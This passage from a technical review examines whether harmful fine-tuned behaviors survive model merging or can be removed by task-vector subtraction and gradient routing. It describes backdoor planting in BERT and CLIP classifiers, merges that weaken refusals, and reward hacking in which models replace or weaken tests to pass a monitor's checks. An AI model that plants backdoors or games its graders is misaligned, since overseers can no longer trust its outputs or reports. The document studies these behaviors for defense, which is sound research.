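Training details could account for some of the disagreement. Domingues and colleagues ran each combination of model and dataset once, with a tenth of the learning rate that Kaczér and colleagues used. Kaczér and colleagues also report single runs. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between score and model size across their eight models. Ministral-3-14B scored highest, at 0.565, well above Llama-3.3-70B at 0.306. Qwen3.8-27B scored lowest, at 0.001, perhaps because LoRA reached only part of its unusual architecture.

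Larger models might also spread a misbehavior more because they learn it more thoroughly, even if they store it no more or less separately than smaller models do. Kaczér and colleagues also tested each model on the subject it was trained on, which allows a rough check. The table divides the misalignment rate on general questions by the rate on that subject. The ratio can exceed 1 because the two sets of questions differ.

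| Training data | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Legal | 1.11 | 1.30 |
| Medical | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Security | 1.56 | 1.61 |

Relative to what the model learned on the subject it was trained on, the misbehavior spread farther at 32B for legal and medical advice and about equally far for code and security. For the three advice datasets, the increase on general questions remains when only coherent answers are counted, so the larger model's better coherence doesn't explain it. Keeping the misbehavior narrow was also harder at 32B. Adding the same 5% of benign data left 3 to 8% of the general misalignment at 7B, but 8 to 22% at 32B.

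## What merging and subtraction do to a harmful fine-tune

If models stored fine-tuned behaviors separately, a harmful behavior would survive merging but be easy to remove deliberately. Suppose a merge adds a harmful task vector $\tau_h$ at strength $\alpha_h$, along with several useful ones. If the task vectors are separable, the useful ones don't change the model's output on inputs that bring out the harmful behavior, so it survives as well as it would if $\tau_h$ were added alone at strength $\alpha_h$. Setting $\alpha_h$ to zero restores the base model's behavior on those inputs and changes nothing elsewhere. Both results would be signs of separate storage, but only clean removal makes a model safer. Survival means that one harmful fine-tune could pass its behavior to every merge that includes it.

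A harmful behavior can also fade in a merge without interference, because most merging rules apply each task vector at less than full strength. Fading is evidence of interference only if it is greater than the lower strength alone would cause.

### Merging with a less safe expert

Early measurements from 2024 used models that newer ones have long surpassed. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024), Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues merged general models trained to refuse harmful requests with specialist models that refused less often. They paired Mistral-7B with MAmmoTH, a science and math model, and Llama-3-8B with OpenBioLLM, a biomedical model. Each model answered 1,733 harmful prompts, and the researchers used a safety classifier to count the safe answers.

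| Safe answers (%) | Mistral and MAmmoTH | Llama and OpenBioLLM |
|---|---|---|
| General model | 91.5 | 97.9 |
| Specialist | 64.8 | 48.3 |
| TIES, settings from a grid search | 72.7 | 89.3 |
| TIES, settings tuned on domain questions | 61.6 | 79.8 |
| TIES, settings tuned on domain questions and refusals | 78.1 | 96.0 |

Every merge was less safe than the general model that went into it, but the drop in safety varied widely. The paper's subtitle, "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", describes the science merges better than the biomedical ones, most of which stayed much closer to the safe model than to the unsafe one.

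The last two rows use the same models and merging rule. They differ only in the examples that guided an evolutionary search for the rule's coefficients and other settings. Adding refusals to those examples raised the biomedical merge's share of safe answers from 79.8% to 96.0%, while its accuracy on biomedical questions barely changed (73.2% to 73.6%). Some settings therefore kept the specialist's knowledge without its weak refusals, as one would expect if the two were at least partly separable. They separated less well in the science pair, whose best merge still gave far fewer safe answers than Mistral.

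Some merges were less safe than any of the models in them. With WizardMath added as a third model, the three models gave 91.6%, 80.0% and 65.0% safe answers on their own, but a TIES merge of them tuned only on domain questions gave 49.1%. Unsafe behavior carried over from one model wouldn't alone produce a result that low. The changes may have interfered with Mistral's refusals, or the search may have chosen coefficients that pushed the merged model beyond any of the three models.

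This also limits the argument in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) that a merge of an instruction-tuned model with its own base model is inherently at least as safe as the base. That may be true for two versions of one model, but it doesn't extend to merges of several experts.

Counting refusals can miss smaller changes. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes a few failures in ordinary merges where the answer wasn't toxic enough to count as a clear violation, but measurements of the model's internals had drifted away from those of its safety-trained expert. The paper's own merging method can use the same kind of measurement as a constraint, so the comparison favors it.

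### Merging a backdoored model with clean ones

Backdoors seemed much more fragile. In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) trained BERT-base, a text model with about 110 million weights, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They altered 20% of the training examples to plant a backdoor that made the model label reviews containing a trigger as negative. Averaging this model with clean sentiment models reduced the attack's success rate, the percentage of triggered positive reviews labeled negative.

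They used up to three clean models, trained on IMDB film reviews, Yelp reviews and Amazon reviews. The table averages the results over the possible choices of clean model.

| Clean models in the average | Strength of the backdoored model | Trigger: rare words | Trigger: an inserted sentence | Trigger: synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.9% |
| One | 1/2 | 87.4% | 65.4% | 80.3% |
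| Two | 1/3 | 40.6% | 15.7% | 51.9% |
| Three | 1/4 | 13.1% | 5.1% | 36.9% |
| A clean model alone | 0 | 8.6% | 3.8% | 21.5% |

The last row is above zero because clean models also misclassify some of these reviews. With three clean models added, attacks using rare words or an inserted sentence succeeded only slightly more often than that baseline, and accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at about 91%. Averaging five models that each had a different backdoor also helped, lowering the average success rate from 95.0% to 25.5%, because each trigger worked in only one of the five.

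Dilution probably explains much of this. Suppose a trigger adds 10 points to the score for "negative" at full strength and needs to add more than 4 to change the label. At half strength it adds 5 and still works, but at a third it adds 3.3 and fails. A backdoor trained for longer might add 20 points and still work at a quarter of its strength. This fits another of the team's results, in which a backdoored model trained for nine passes through the data still had a 67.3% success rate after being averaged with a clean model trained for three.

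Dilution can't fully explain the effect of merging, though. The inserted-sentence attack worked 99.4% of the time after averaging with the IMDB model, 72.9% with the Yelp model and 23.9% with the Amazon model. The backdoored model had half the weight in all three merges, so the differences must come from how much each clean model's task vector interfered with the backdoor.

Weight disentanglement is defined for tasks with no inputs in common, so this isn't quite a failure of it. The inputs overlap here, because a clean sentiment model has learned to label a positive review as positive even when it contains a trigger. A backdoor might survive much better in a merge with experts on unrelated tasks, which haven't learned to label reviews.

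### Which behaviors a merge dilutes

The two 2024 results can be reconciled if merging mainly weakens whatever only a minority of the models have learned. In the backdoor experiments, all the models could classify sentiment and only one had the backdoor, so averaging kept the skill and diluted the attack. In the safety experiments, the strong refusals came from one model, so the merge diluted them. Unsafe answers can therefore increase without any harmful task vector surviving, because the specialists mostly lacked safety training and no one had deliberately trained them to do harm.

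The choice of merging coefficients also contributes to the difference between the two results. Arora and colleagues gave every model equal weight, while Hammoud and colleagues chose settings to maximize accuracy in the specialist's domain, which can favor the less safe model. Adding a third model to Hammoud and colleagues' merge didn't solve the problem, because that model also had weaker refusals. Adding experts to a merge therefore helps only to the extent that they don't share the bad behavior.

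Merging doesn't affect knowledge the way it affects refusals. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* tested merges of instruction-tuned models with their own base models, for Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B. As the base model's share grew, scores on a test of toxic text fell toward the base model's level. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly moved, staying between 60 and 62% for Qwen. This is probably because both models already had the knowledge from pre-training, so changing their proportions couldn't dilute it. Subtracting a fine-tuning task vector wouldn't reliably remove it either.

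Researchers could separate dilution from interference by comparing the merged model with the base model plus only the harmful task vector, added at the same strength as in the merge (a quarter, for example). Any difference between the two models on the harmful inputs would come from the other experts. Neither the backdoor results nor the safety results above include this control.

### Subtracting toxicity from GPT-2

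In 2022, Ilharco and colleagues ran the original test of removal, using task arithmetic to make GPT-2 Large less toxic.

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on online comments with a toxicity score above 0.8.
2. Compute the toxic task vector from that copy.
3. Multiply that vector by a scaling factor, chosen on held-out data, and subtract the result from the original model's weights.
4. Generate a thousand texts with the edited model, measure how many are toxic, and check its general language ability on Wikipedia articles.

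That last check uses perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 16 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely options at every step.

| Model | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector instead | 4.8% | 16.4 |
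| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to predict toxic comments badly | 0.0% | over 10 billion |

Subtracting the task vector cut toxic outputs by a factor of six and worked better than fine-tuning on polite comments. A random vector had no effect, so the vector's direction mattered. Training the model directly to get worse at toxic comments destroyed its ability to write.

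The low perplexity is weaker evidence that subtraction left other behavior unchanged. Fine-tuning on toxic comments made more than half of the model's outputs toxic but raised perplexity by only 0.2, so perplexity could easily miss damage to other abilities too.

The experiment also weakened a tendency from pre-training rather than a fine-tuned behavior. The original GPT-2 had never trained on the toxic comments, and the team moved its weights in the opposite direction to a fine-tune on them. The result suggests that pre-trained and fine-tuned toxicity depend on some of the same weight directions.

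Removing a known task vector from a merge can be trivial by comparison. If someone built the model by task arithmetic, subtracting the harmful vector at the strength it went in gives exactly the weights that the merge would have had without it:

$$(\theta_0+\alpha_h\tau_h+\alpha_1\tau_1)-\alpha_h\tau_h=\theta_0+\alpha_1\tau_1$$

This subtraction works however badly the two vectors interfere, so it isn't evidence for or against separate storage. With TIES, the changes from each expert depend on the others, so one would have to redo the merge without the harmful expert. Removal does test for separate storage when the model learned a useful skill after the harmful behavior or together with it. The skill may then depend on the harmful changes, and subtracting them would leave a combination of weights that no one had trained.

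### What later removal methods achieved

Later work found that subtraction has side effects. In their 2026 survey, Song and Zheng warn that subtracting a task vector too strongly often makes a language model less fluent and worse at its tasks. They also note that subtracting the vector of a model's safety training can make the model unsafe. No single edit that Nadaf made to a trained model's weights removed emergent misalignment.

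Task arithmetic can also add safe behavior. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) reports that domain-expert models became safer after merging with a safety-aligned model. But a model that refuses more harmful requests may also refuse more harmless ones. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) found that existing merging methods didn't resolve this conflict.

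Backdoors allow a cleaner definition of the harmful part. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, fine-tuned CLIP image classifiers on the same task with and without a backdoor, and subtracted one set of weights from the other:

$$\text{backdoor vector}=\theta_{\text{backdoored}}-\theta_{\text{clean}}$$

Both models learned the ordinary task, so most of what they learned about it should cancel out. Adding the vector to a clean model at increasing strength sharply raised the attack's success rate, while accuracy on normal pictures stayed stable.

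The vectors for different backdoors were far from orthogonal. Their average cosine similarity was between 0.60 and 0.72, depending on the dataset, for triggers optimized against weaknesses in the base model, and between 0.39 and 0.47 for simpler fixed triggers. Part of this similarity may come from the subtraction itself. If both vectors come from subtracting the same clean model, they share that model's training noise with a minus sign. Subtracting one model from two others would give a cosine of 0.5 even if the three differed only by unrelated noise of equal length.

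The overlap was enough to support a defense in which a defender trains a backdoor with a known trigger, such as a white square, and subtracts its vector during the merge to try to weaken an unknown backdoor. Pawlak and colleagues tested this against a backdoor designed to survive merging, in merges of one backdoored model with nine clean ones. At the highest of the three strengths they report, subtraction lowered the attack's success rate from 27.3% to 11.1% on one dataset and from 84.0% to 50.7% on another. Accuracy fell by about 0.7 percentage points on both. Against a stronger attack on the second dataset, the success rate stayed above 99%.

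This partial success is evidence against fully separate storage, at least in these image models. If each backdoor had its own weight directions, subtracting the white-square backdoor would not have affected the others.

### Survival and removal by model size

If larger models store fine-tuned behaviors more separately, a harmful task vector should survive merging better in them at a given strength, and subtracting it should do less damage to their other behaviors. There is little evidence for either prediction. Hammoud and colleagues used only models with 7 or 8 billion weights, as did the work on combining domain and alignment vectors, which cautions that its findings might vary with scale.

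Arora and colleagues tested merging on models of several sizes. After merging, the average success rate of five backdoor attacks on film reviews was 23.1% for BERT-base, 19.1% for RoBERTa-large and 17.0% for both Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. The backdoors survived slightly less well in the larger models, the opposite of what we would expect if larger models stored fine-tuned behaviors separately. But the models come from different families, and the team used LoRA to fine-tune only the two 7B models. Larger clean models may also misclassify fewer triggered reviews, which would lower the success rate regardless of how the behaviors are stored.

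Ilharco and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled comparison, a subtraction test on three CLIP models. They subtracted the task vectors for eight image tasks one at a time and used ImageNet to check for damage.

| Model | Target tasks, before → after | ImageNet, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 48.3% → 24.0% | 63.4% → 60.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.2% → 21.3% | 68.3% → 65.4% |
| ViT-L/14 | 64.8% → 19.0% | 75.5% → 72.9% |

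The largest model kept 29% of its accuracy on the target tasks, compared with 50% for ViT-B/32, and both lost about the same amount of accuracy on ImageNet. This agrees with the prediction that removal gets cleaner with size. But ViT-B/16, which has about as many weights as ViT-B/32, kept 39%, so something other than size accounts for a large part of the trend. The tasks were also harmless, and the models could already partly do them before fine-tuning.

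For language models, Ilharco and colleagues tried their toxicity edit on several sizes of GPT-2, the largest of which has only about 1.5 billion weights. To test current models, researchers would train the same harmful behavior into several sizes of one model family until it was equally strong in each. They would then merge each harmful expert with the same clean experts at fixed coefficients, and compare the result with the harmful vector alone at the same strength. To test removal, they would subtract a harmful vector obtained from a separate training run and measure a wide range of other abilities.

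### When the harmful update is unknown

Subtraction worked on toxicity because the team could collect toxic comments and train a model on nothing else. A developer whose model picked up a misbehavior somewhere in a large fine-tune has only the total change to the weights:

$$\tau=\tau_{\text{useful}}+\tau_{\text{harmful}}$$

Subtracting all of $\tau$ also removes everything useful that the fine-tune added. Subtracting only the harmful part requires knowing what that part is, and $\tau$ alone doesn't determine it. In a model with two weights, a total change of (3, 1) could be a useful (3, 0) plus a harmful (0, 1), or a useful (1, 2) plus a harmful (2, −1). Even if the behaviors were perfectly separable, we couldn't tell from the weights alone which direction belongs to which behavior.

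Comparing the model with a copy fine-tuned without the harmful examples, as in the definition of a backdoor vector, would isolate the harmful part. But to train that copy, the developer has to know which examples to leave out. Once the copy exists, deploying it is simpler than repairing the bad model.

Another option is to train a separate copy of the model to misbehave and subtract the resulting task vector. Some later methods extract a safety vector similarly, by fine-tuning an additional safe or harmful model. The developer then has to guess what the misbehavior is, and the substitute vector has to share weight directions with the real harmful update. If behaviors were stored more separately, subtracting one harmful behavior would do less to any other, so a substitute would be less useful. Removal would be cleaner, though, for a developer who has the exact update.

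Other repair methods do not need the harmful update. *SafeMERGE*, tested on 7B models, compares a fine-tuned model with a safety-aligned one layer by layer, and merges in the aligned layers only where a cosine measure shows that the fine-tuned ones have moved away from safe behavior. This comparison might miss a backdoor that leaves normal refusals intact. *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* builds on the finding that neurons change in similar ways when a network unlearns random data and when it unlearns a backdoor. The method merges a pruned copy of the network with the backdoored original, and needs neither clean nor poisoned data.

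Averaging with clean models also requires no knowledge of the attack, but it needs other models that learned the same task from the same base and don't misbehave in the same way. If the misbehavior was already in the base model, every model fine-tuned from it inherits the misbehavior, and averaging leaves it at full strength.

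## Training a model to keep knowledge in chosen weights

Subtracting a harmful update requires knowing which part of the weight change is harmful, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't show which part that is. A developer can avoid the problem by deciding before training which weights each kind of text may change. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach for neural networks, including small language models. The method deliberately separates knowledge during training, which ordinary fine-tuning does at best as a by-product. Developers can then delete the chosen weights to test how well the separation worked.

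This training also lets researchers measure how much knowledge ends up in the wrong weights. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) found that this amount falls as models grow, though all the models it compared were tiny.

### Selective gradient masking

In their version of the method, Shilov and colleagues train a model from scratch so that they can later remove one domain of knowledge, the target. Each layer has attention heads and a feed-forward network, whose hidden units process each position in the text separately.

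1. Set aside a small part of every layer for the target. In the first experiment, this was 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units.
2. Sort the training text into three groups: labeled target text, labeled ordinary text, and unlabeled text, which may contain both kinds.
3. On labeled target text, run the whole model and compute the gradients as usual. Then set the gradients of all the other weights to zero, so that only the set-aside weights change.
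4. On labeled ordinary text, switch the set-aside weights off. The remaining weights have to predict the text without them, and only the remaining weights change.
5. On unlabeled text, train the whole model normally.
6. After training, delete the target knowledge by setting the set-aside weights to zero.

In a model with one set-aside weight and one remaining weight, training on a target sentence might normally change them by +0.3 and +0.5. If the sentence has a label, the changes are +0.3 and 0. If it has no label, both weights change as normal, and the +0.5 stays in the model after the set-aside weight is deleted.

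Cloud and colleagues' older method blocked gradients at the activations instead of at the weights. This disrupts training because it also cuts off gradients to earlier layers, and it still lets target text change some weights outside the chosen set. Shilov and colleagues tested both methods on Wikipedia articles, with biology as the target. The older method finished training with about the same losses that a model trained without the biology articles had reached a fifth of the way through its training.

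### How much unlabeled text leaks

The first experiment used children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. The team left some of the Spanish stories unlabeled to imitate a developer who can't find every harmful document. Leakage measures how much the remaining weights learned from those unlabeled stories.

The team trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish, and recorded each model's loss on Spanish text. They then looked up how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to match the masked model's loss after the deletion:

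$$\text{leakage}=\frac{\text{target tokens that give the same loss in ordinary training}}{\text{unlabeled target tokens}}$$

With 20% of the Spanish text unlabeled, the masked model was trained on 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, its loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.007. The usual alternative, data filtering, removes the labeled target text and trains normally on the rest. Its leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns from the unlabeled target text as it would from any other text.

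With a leakage of 0.007, the model probably kept more than 0.7% of its Spanish. Leakage is measured as a share of tokens, and a model learns much more from the first million tokens of a language than from the hundredth million.

The measure may also understate leakage. Deleting weights can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to Spanish words, which raises the loss even if the model still knows some Spanish. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other experiments by training an adjustment for each token, but they left it out of the leakage measurements to keep the comparison between model sizes simple.

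### Leakage by model size

The team measured leakage in models with 8, 18, 34 and 64 million weights. Larger models leaked less, whatever share of the Spanish text was unlabeled. In the 64-million-weight model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabeled.

This is more direct evidence about storage than merging scores or angles between task vectors, because deleting the set-aside weights tests where the knowledge is. The trend is also in the direction the separate-storage explanation predicts, but other things changed with size too. The shares below are calculated from the published settings.

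| | 8M model | 64M model |
|---|---|---|
| Set-aside hidden units per layer | 64 of 512 (12.5%) | 64 of 2,048 (3.1%) |
| Word-fragment vectors, share of all weights | 83% | 40% |
| Training steps | 3,989 | 33,120 |

The number of set-aside units per layer was fixed, so the larger models had a smaller share of their units available for Spanish, yet they still leaked less. That makes the result more impressive, but it doesn't show what would happen if the number of set-aside units grew with the model.

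The vectors that represent word fragments may also explain the trend. Text in both languages could change these vectors, and the deletion didn't remove them. As a result, 83% of the smallest model's weights could learn from even labeled Spanish text and survive the deletion, compared with 40% of the largest model's. The larger models also trained for longer, so they saw more labeled Spanish text from which to learn which weights should store Spanish.

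Even the largest of these models is less than a hundredth the size of the 7B models common in merging studies. The trend is also weaker evidence about ordinary fine-tuning, which doesn't use labels to assign each behavior a place in the model. The result suggests that larger models are better at keeping knowledge where training has started to put it, but they may not separate it on their own.

### Why unlabeled text follows the labeled text

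Cloud and colleagues used the term "absorption" for the underlying effect, in which routing a narrow set of labeled examples also draws in related knowledge from unlabeled ones. In one test they trained a 303M-parameter model and routed the gradients for the word "California" to one number in its activations. That number also became associated with Oregon, Sacramento and other related words, which they hadn't routed.

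Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in the gradients of a model trained with all the Spanish text labeled. They gave it new stories with the masking turned off and measured the length of the gradient relative to the length of the weights. By this measure, Spanish stories mostly updated the set-aside weights and English stories mostly updated the remaining ones. Unlabeled Spanish text would therefore tend to reinforce the part of the model that already handles Spanish.

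The gradient lengths can't fully explain the low leakage, though. The remaining weights received almost as large an update from Spanish stories as from English ones, so they should have learned a good deal of Spanish. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size, but they didn't measure the direction.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

In a more realistic test, the team trained a 254M-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with biology as the target. The labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier, so they contained natural errors, such as biology in an article labeled as medicine. For comparison, the team trained one model without the biology articles (the weak filter) and another without the biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science articles (the strict filter).

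The table gives each model's loss as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model trained on all the articles reaches the same loss with 38% less computation than its full training run.

| Model | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking, after deletion | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |

Masking removed slightly more biology knowledge than the strict filter and did less damage to related subjects. It slightly reduced general knowledge, while the filtered models gained some because they were trained on more general text with the saved computation.

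But the masked model was poor at biology even before the deletion, with a penalty of 85%. The masking had kept it from learning biology well, so most of the missing knowledge had never been in the set-aside weights. A less strict version, which set aside 256 hidden units per layer and let biology text change some shared weights, is better evidence of storage. Its biology penalty was 30% before the deletion and 88% after, so the deleted weights had been responsible for most of what it knew about biology.

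The team also tested whether training could quickly recover biology knowledge from the remaining weights. They fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of the unfiltered model.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, a standard unlearning method | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
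| Masking, after deletion | 350 | 92 million |

RMU fine-tunes a trained model to scramble its internal representations of the target text. The RMU model recovered quickly, which suggests that the knowledge was still there, whereas the masked model relearned biology about as slowly as a model that had never trained on the biology articles.

A generally weaker model might also relearn more slowly, so the team repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general knowledge matched the masked model's. The masked model still took about as many steps to relearn as the weakly filtered one. But its biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that the deletion had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

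### Follow-ups on larger models

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method, GRAM, on models from 50M to 5B parameters. GRAM adds a small module to every layer for each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text from a domain always updates that domain's module but updates the shared weights only some of the time. The modules grow with the model, so the number of set-aside units isn't fixed in this comparison.

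As models grew, removing a module left them further behind an ordinary model of the same size on that domain, measured by the share of the ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. The same happened with data filtering, where the model never trains on the domain at all. Better separation inside the model can't explain the trend, because it also appears in filtered models, which have no knowledge of the domain to separate. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general language patterns, which they can pick up from any text, while larger ones learn more that is specific to a domain. They caution that larger models are still better at the removed domains in absolute terms.

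Extending the leakage result would require varying the share of unlabeled text at several model sizes, but incomplete labels were tested only at 400M. With half the labels missing, the GRAM model's loss on the removed domains matched that of an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while a filtered model's loss matched that of an ordinary model 85% of the way through. Absorption therefore seems to work at 400M, but the test doesn't show how it changes with size.

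GRAM also allows a comparison with merging. The team trained an 800M-parameter model without data from the four domains, then fine-tuned a separate LoRA adapter on each domain. Activating all four adapters at once, which is much like adding task vectors, reduced performance in every category. GRAM's modules had trained together with the shared weights, and activating all of them did not reduce performance on virology.

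Making the domains separable in function took extra training, even though each had its own weights. In a 26M-parameter model trained on children's stories, ordinary stories scored 0.98 with every module removed but only 0.87 with one module active, so the module was interfering with text outside its topic. When the team sometimes activated a random module while training on ordinary stories, both scores came to about 0.93.

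*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) assigns each source of training text its own random selection of neurons from a shared pool. Each selection must be large enough for what it stores. *LACUNA* (2026) trained personal facts into chosen weights of 1B and 7B models. Neither model memorized the facts usably when training could change only 1 or 2% of its weights, but both could with 5%. One percent of the 7B model is about 70 million weights, more than 5% of the 1B model, so the number of weights alone doesn't determine what fits.

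Moving knowledge after ordinary training is harder. Jin, Ma and colleagues (*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, 2026) worked with already trained mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer sends a token to a few of its many feed-forward networks. (These networks are also called experts, but they aren't separately fine-tuned models.) The team added new networks, used gradient masking to move hazardous biology knowledge into them, and then removed them. Some of the knowledge remained in the original networks and the attention weights, so they also applied a light round of RMU.

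The result held up after 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning. A 35B model's score on a test of hazardous biology knowledge rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, while the score with the best competing method rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. But moving this knowledge wouldn't have required so much training if the original 35B model had already stored it separately.

### Routing a behavior

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied routing to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score from its grader without doing the task as intended. They added two adapters to an already trained model, one to keep and one to delete. During reinforcement learning, a monitor flagged some of the hacks. Flagged attempts updated only the adapter to be deleted, and all other attempts updated both.

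In the main experiment, an 8B model had to return a solution to each arithmetic puzzle along with a test of that solution. The monitor could detect only one hack, replacing the test with one that always passes. When the team penalized flagged attempts, the model stopped using this hack and instead removed one of the puzzle's rules from the test in about 26% of attempts. With routing, the model hacked in up to 38% of attempts during training, but almost never after the team deleted the adapter. A model trained without routing still hacked in about 22% of attempts after the team deleted an adapter from it, so routing affected where the model learned the behavior.

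This doesn't show that the adapter absorbed hacks the monitor had missed, because the model never started using the undetectable ones. The flagged hack already earned full reward, so the model could gain little by using others. In toy tasks with a 135M-parameter model, undetectable hacks appeared throughout training in some cases, and the deletion suppressed them too. However, gradient lengths did not clearly separate the two adapters in these tasks, whereas they had for Spanish and English, and Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak. Once one adapter produces a hack, the other probably has less to learn from it, which would reduce leakage even without absorption.

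A test on a 32B model is also hard to explain by storage alone. The team fine-tuned the model on records of coding tasks, half of which contained hacks, and labeled only a fifth of the hacks. They then instructed it to hack on 99 new tasks. After the deletion, it never hacked. The original model and one trained on perfectly filtered data both hacked about 30% of the time. If the deletion had only removed a stored behavior, the model should have hacked about as often as the one trained on filtered data. Since the original weights were frozen, the adapter the team kept must have learned something that made hacking less likely.

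The 135M, 8B and 32B models were trained on different tasks and in different ways, so the results don't show whether a behavior becomes easier to confine as models grow. Routing can also put useful skills in the adapter that the developer later deletes. In some toy tasks, the model learned less of the intended task than with a simple penalty.
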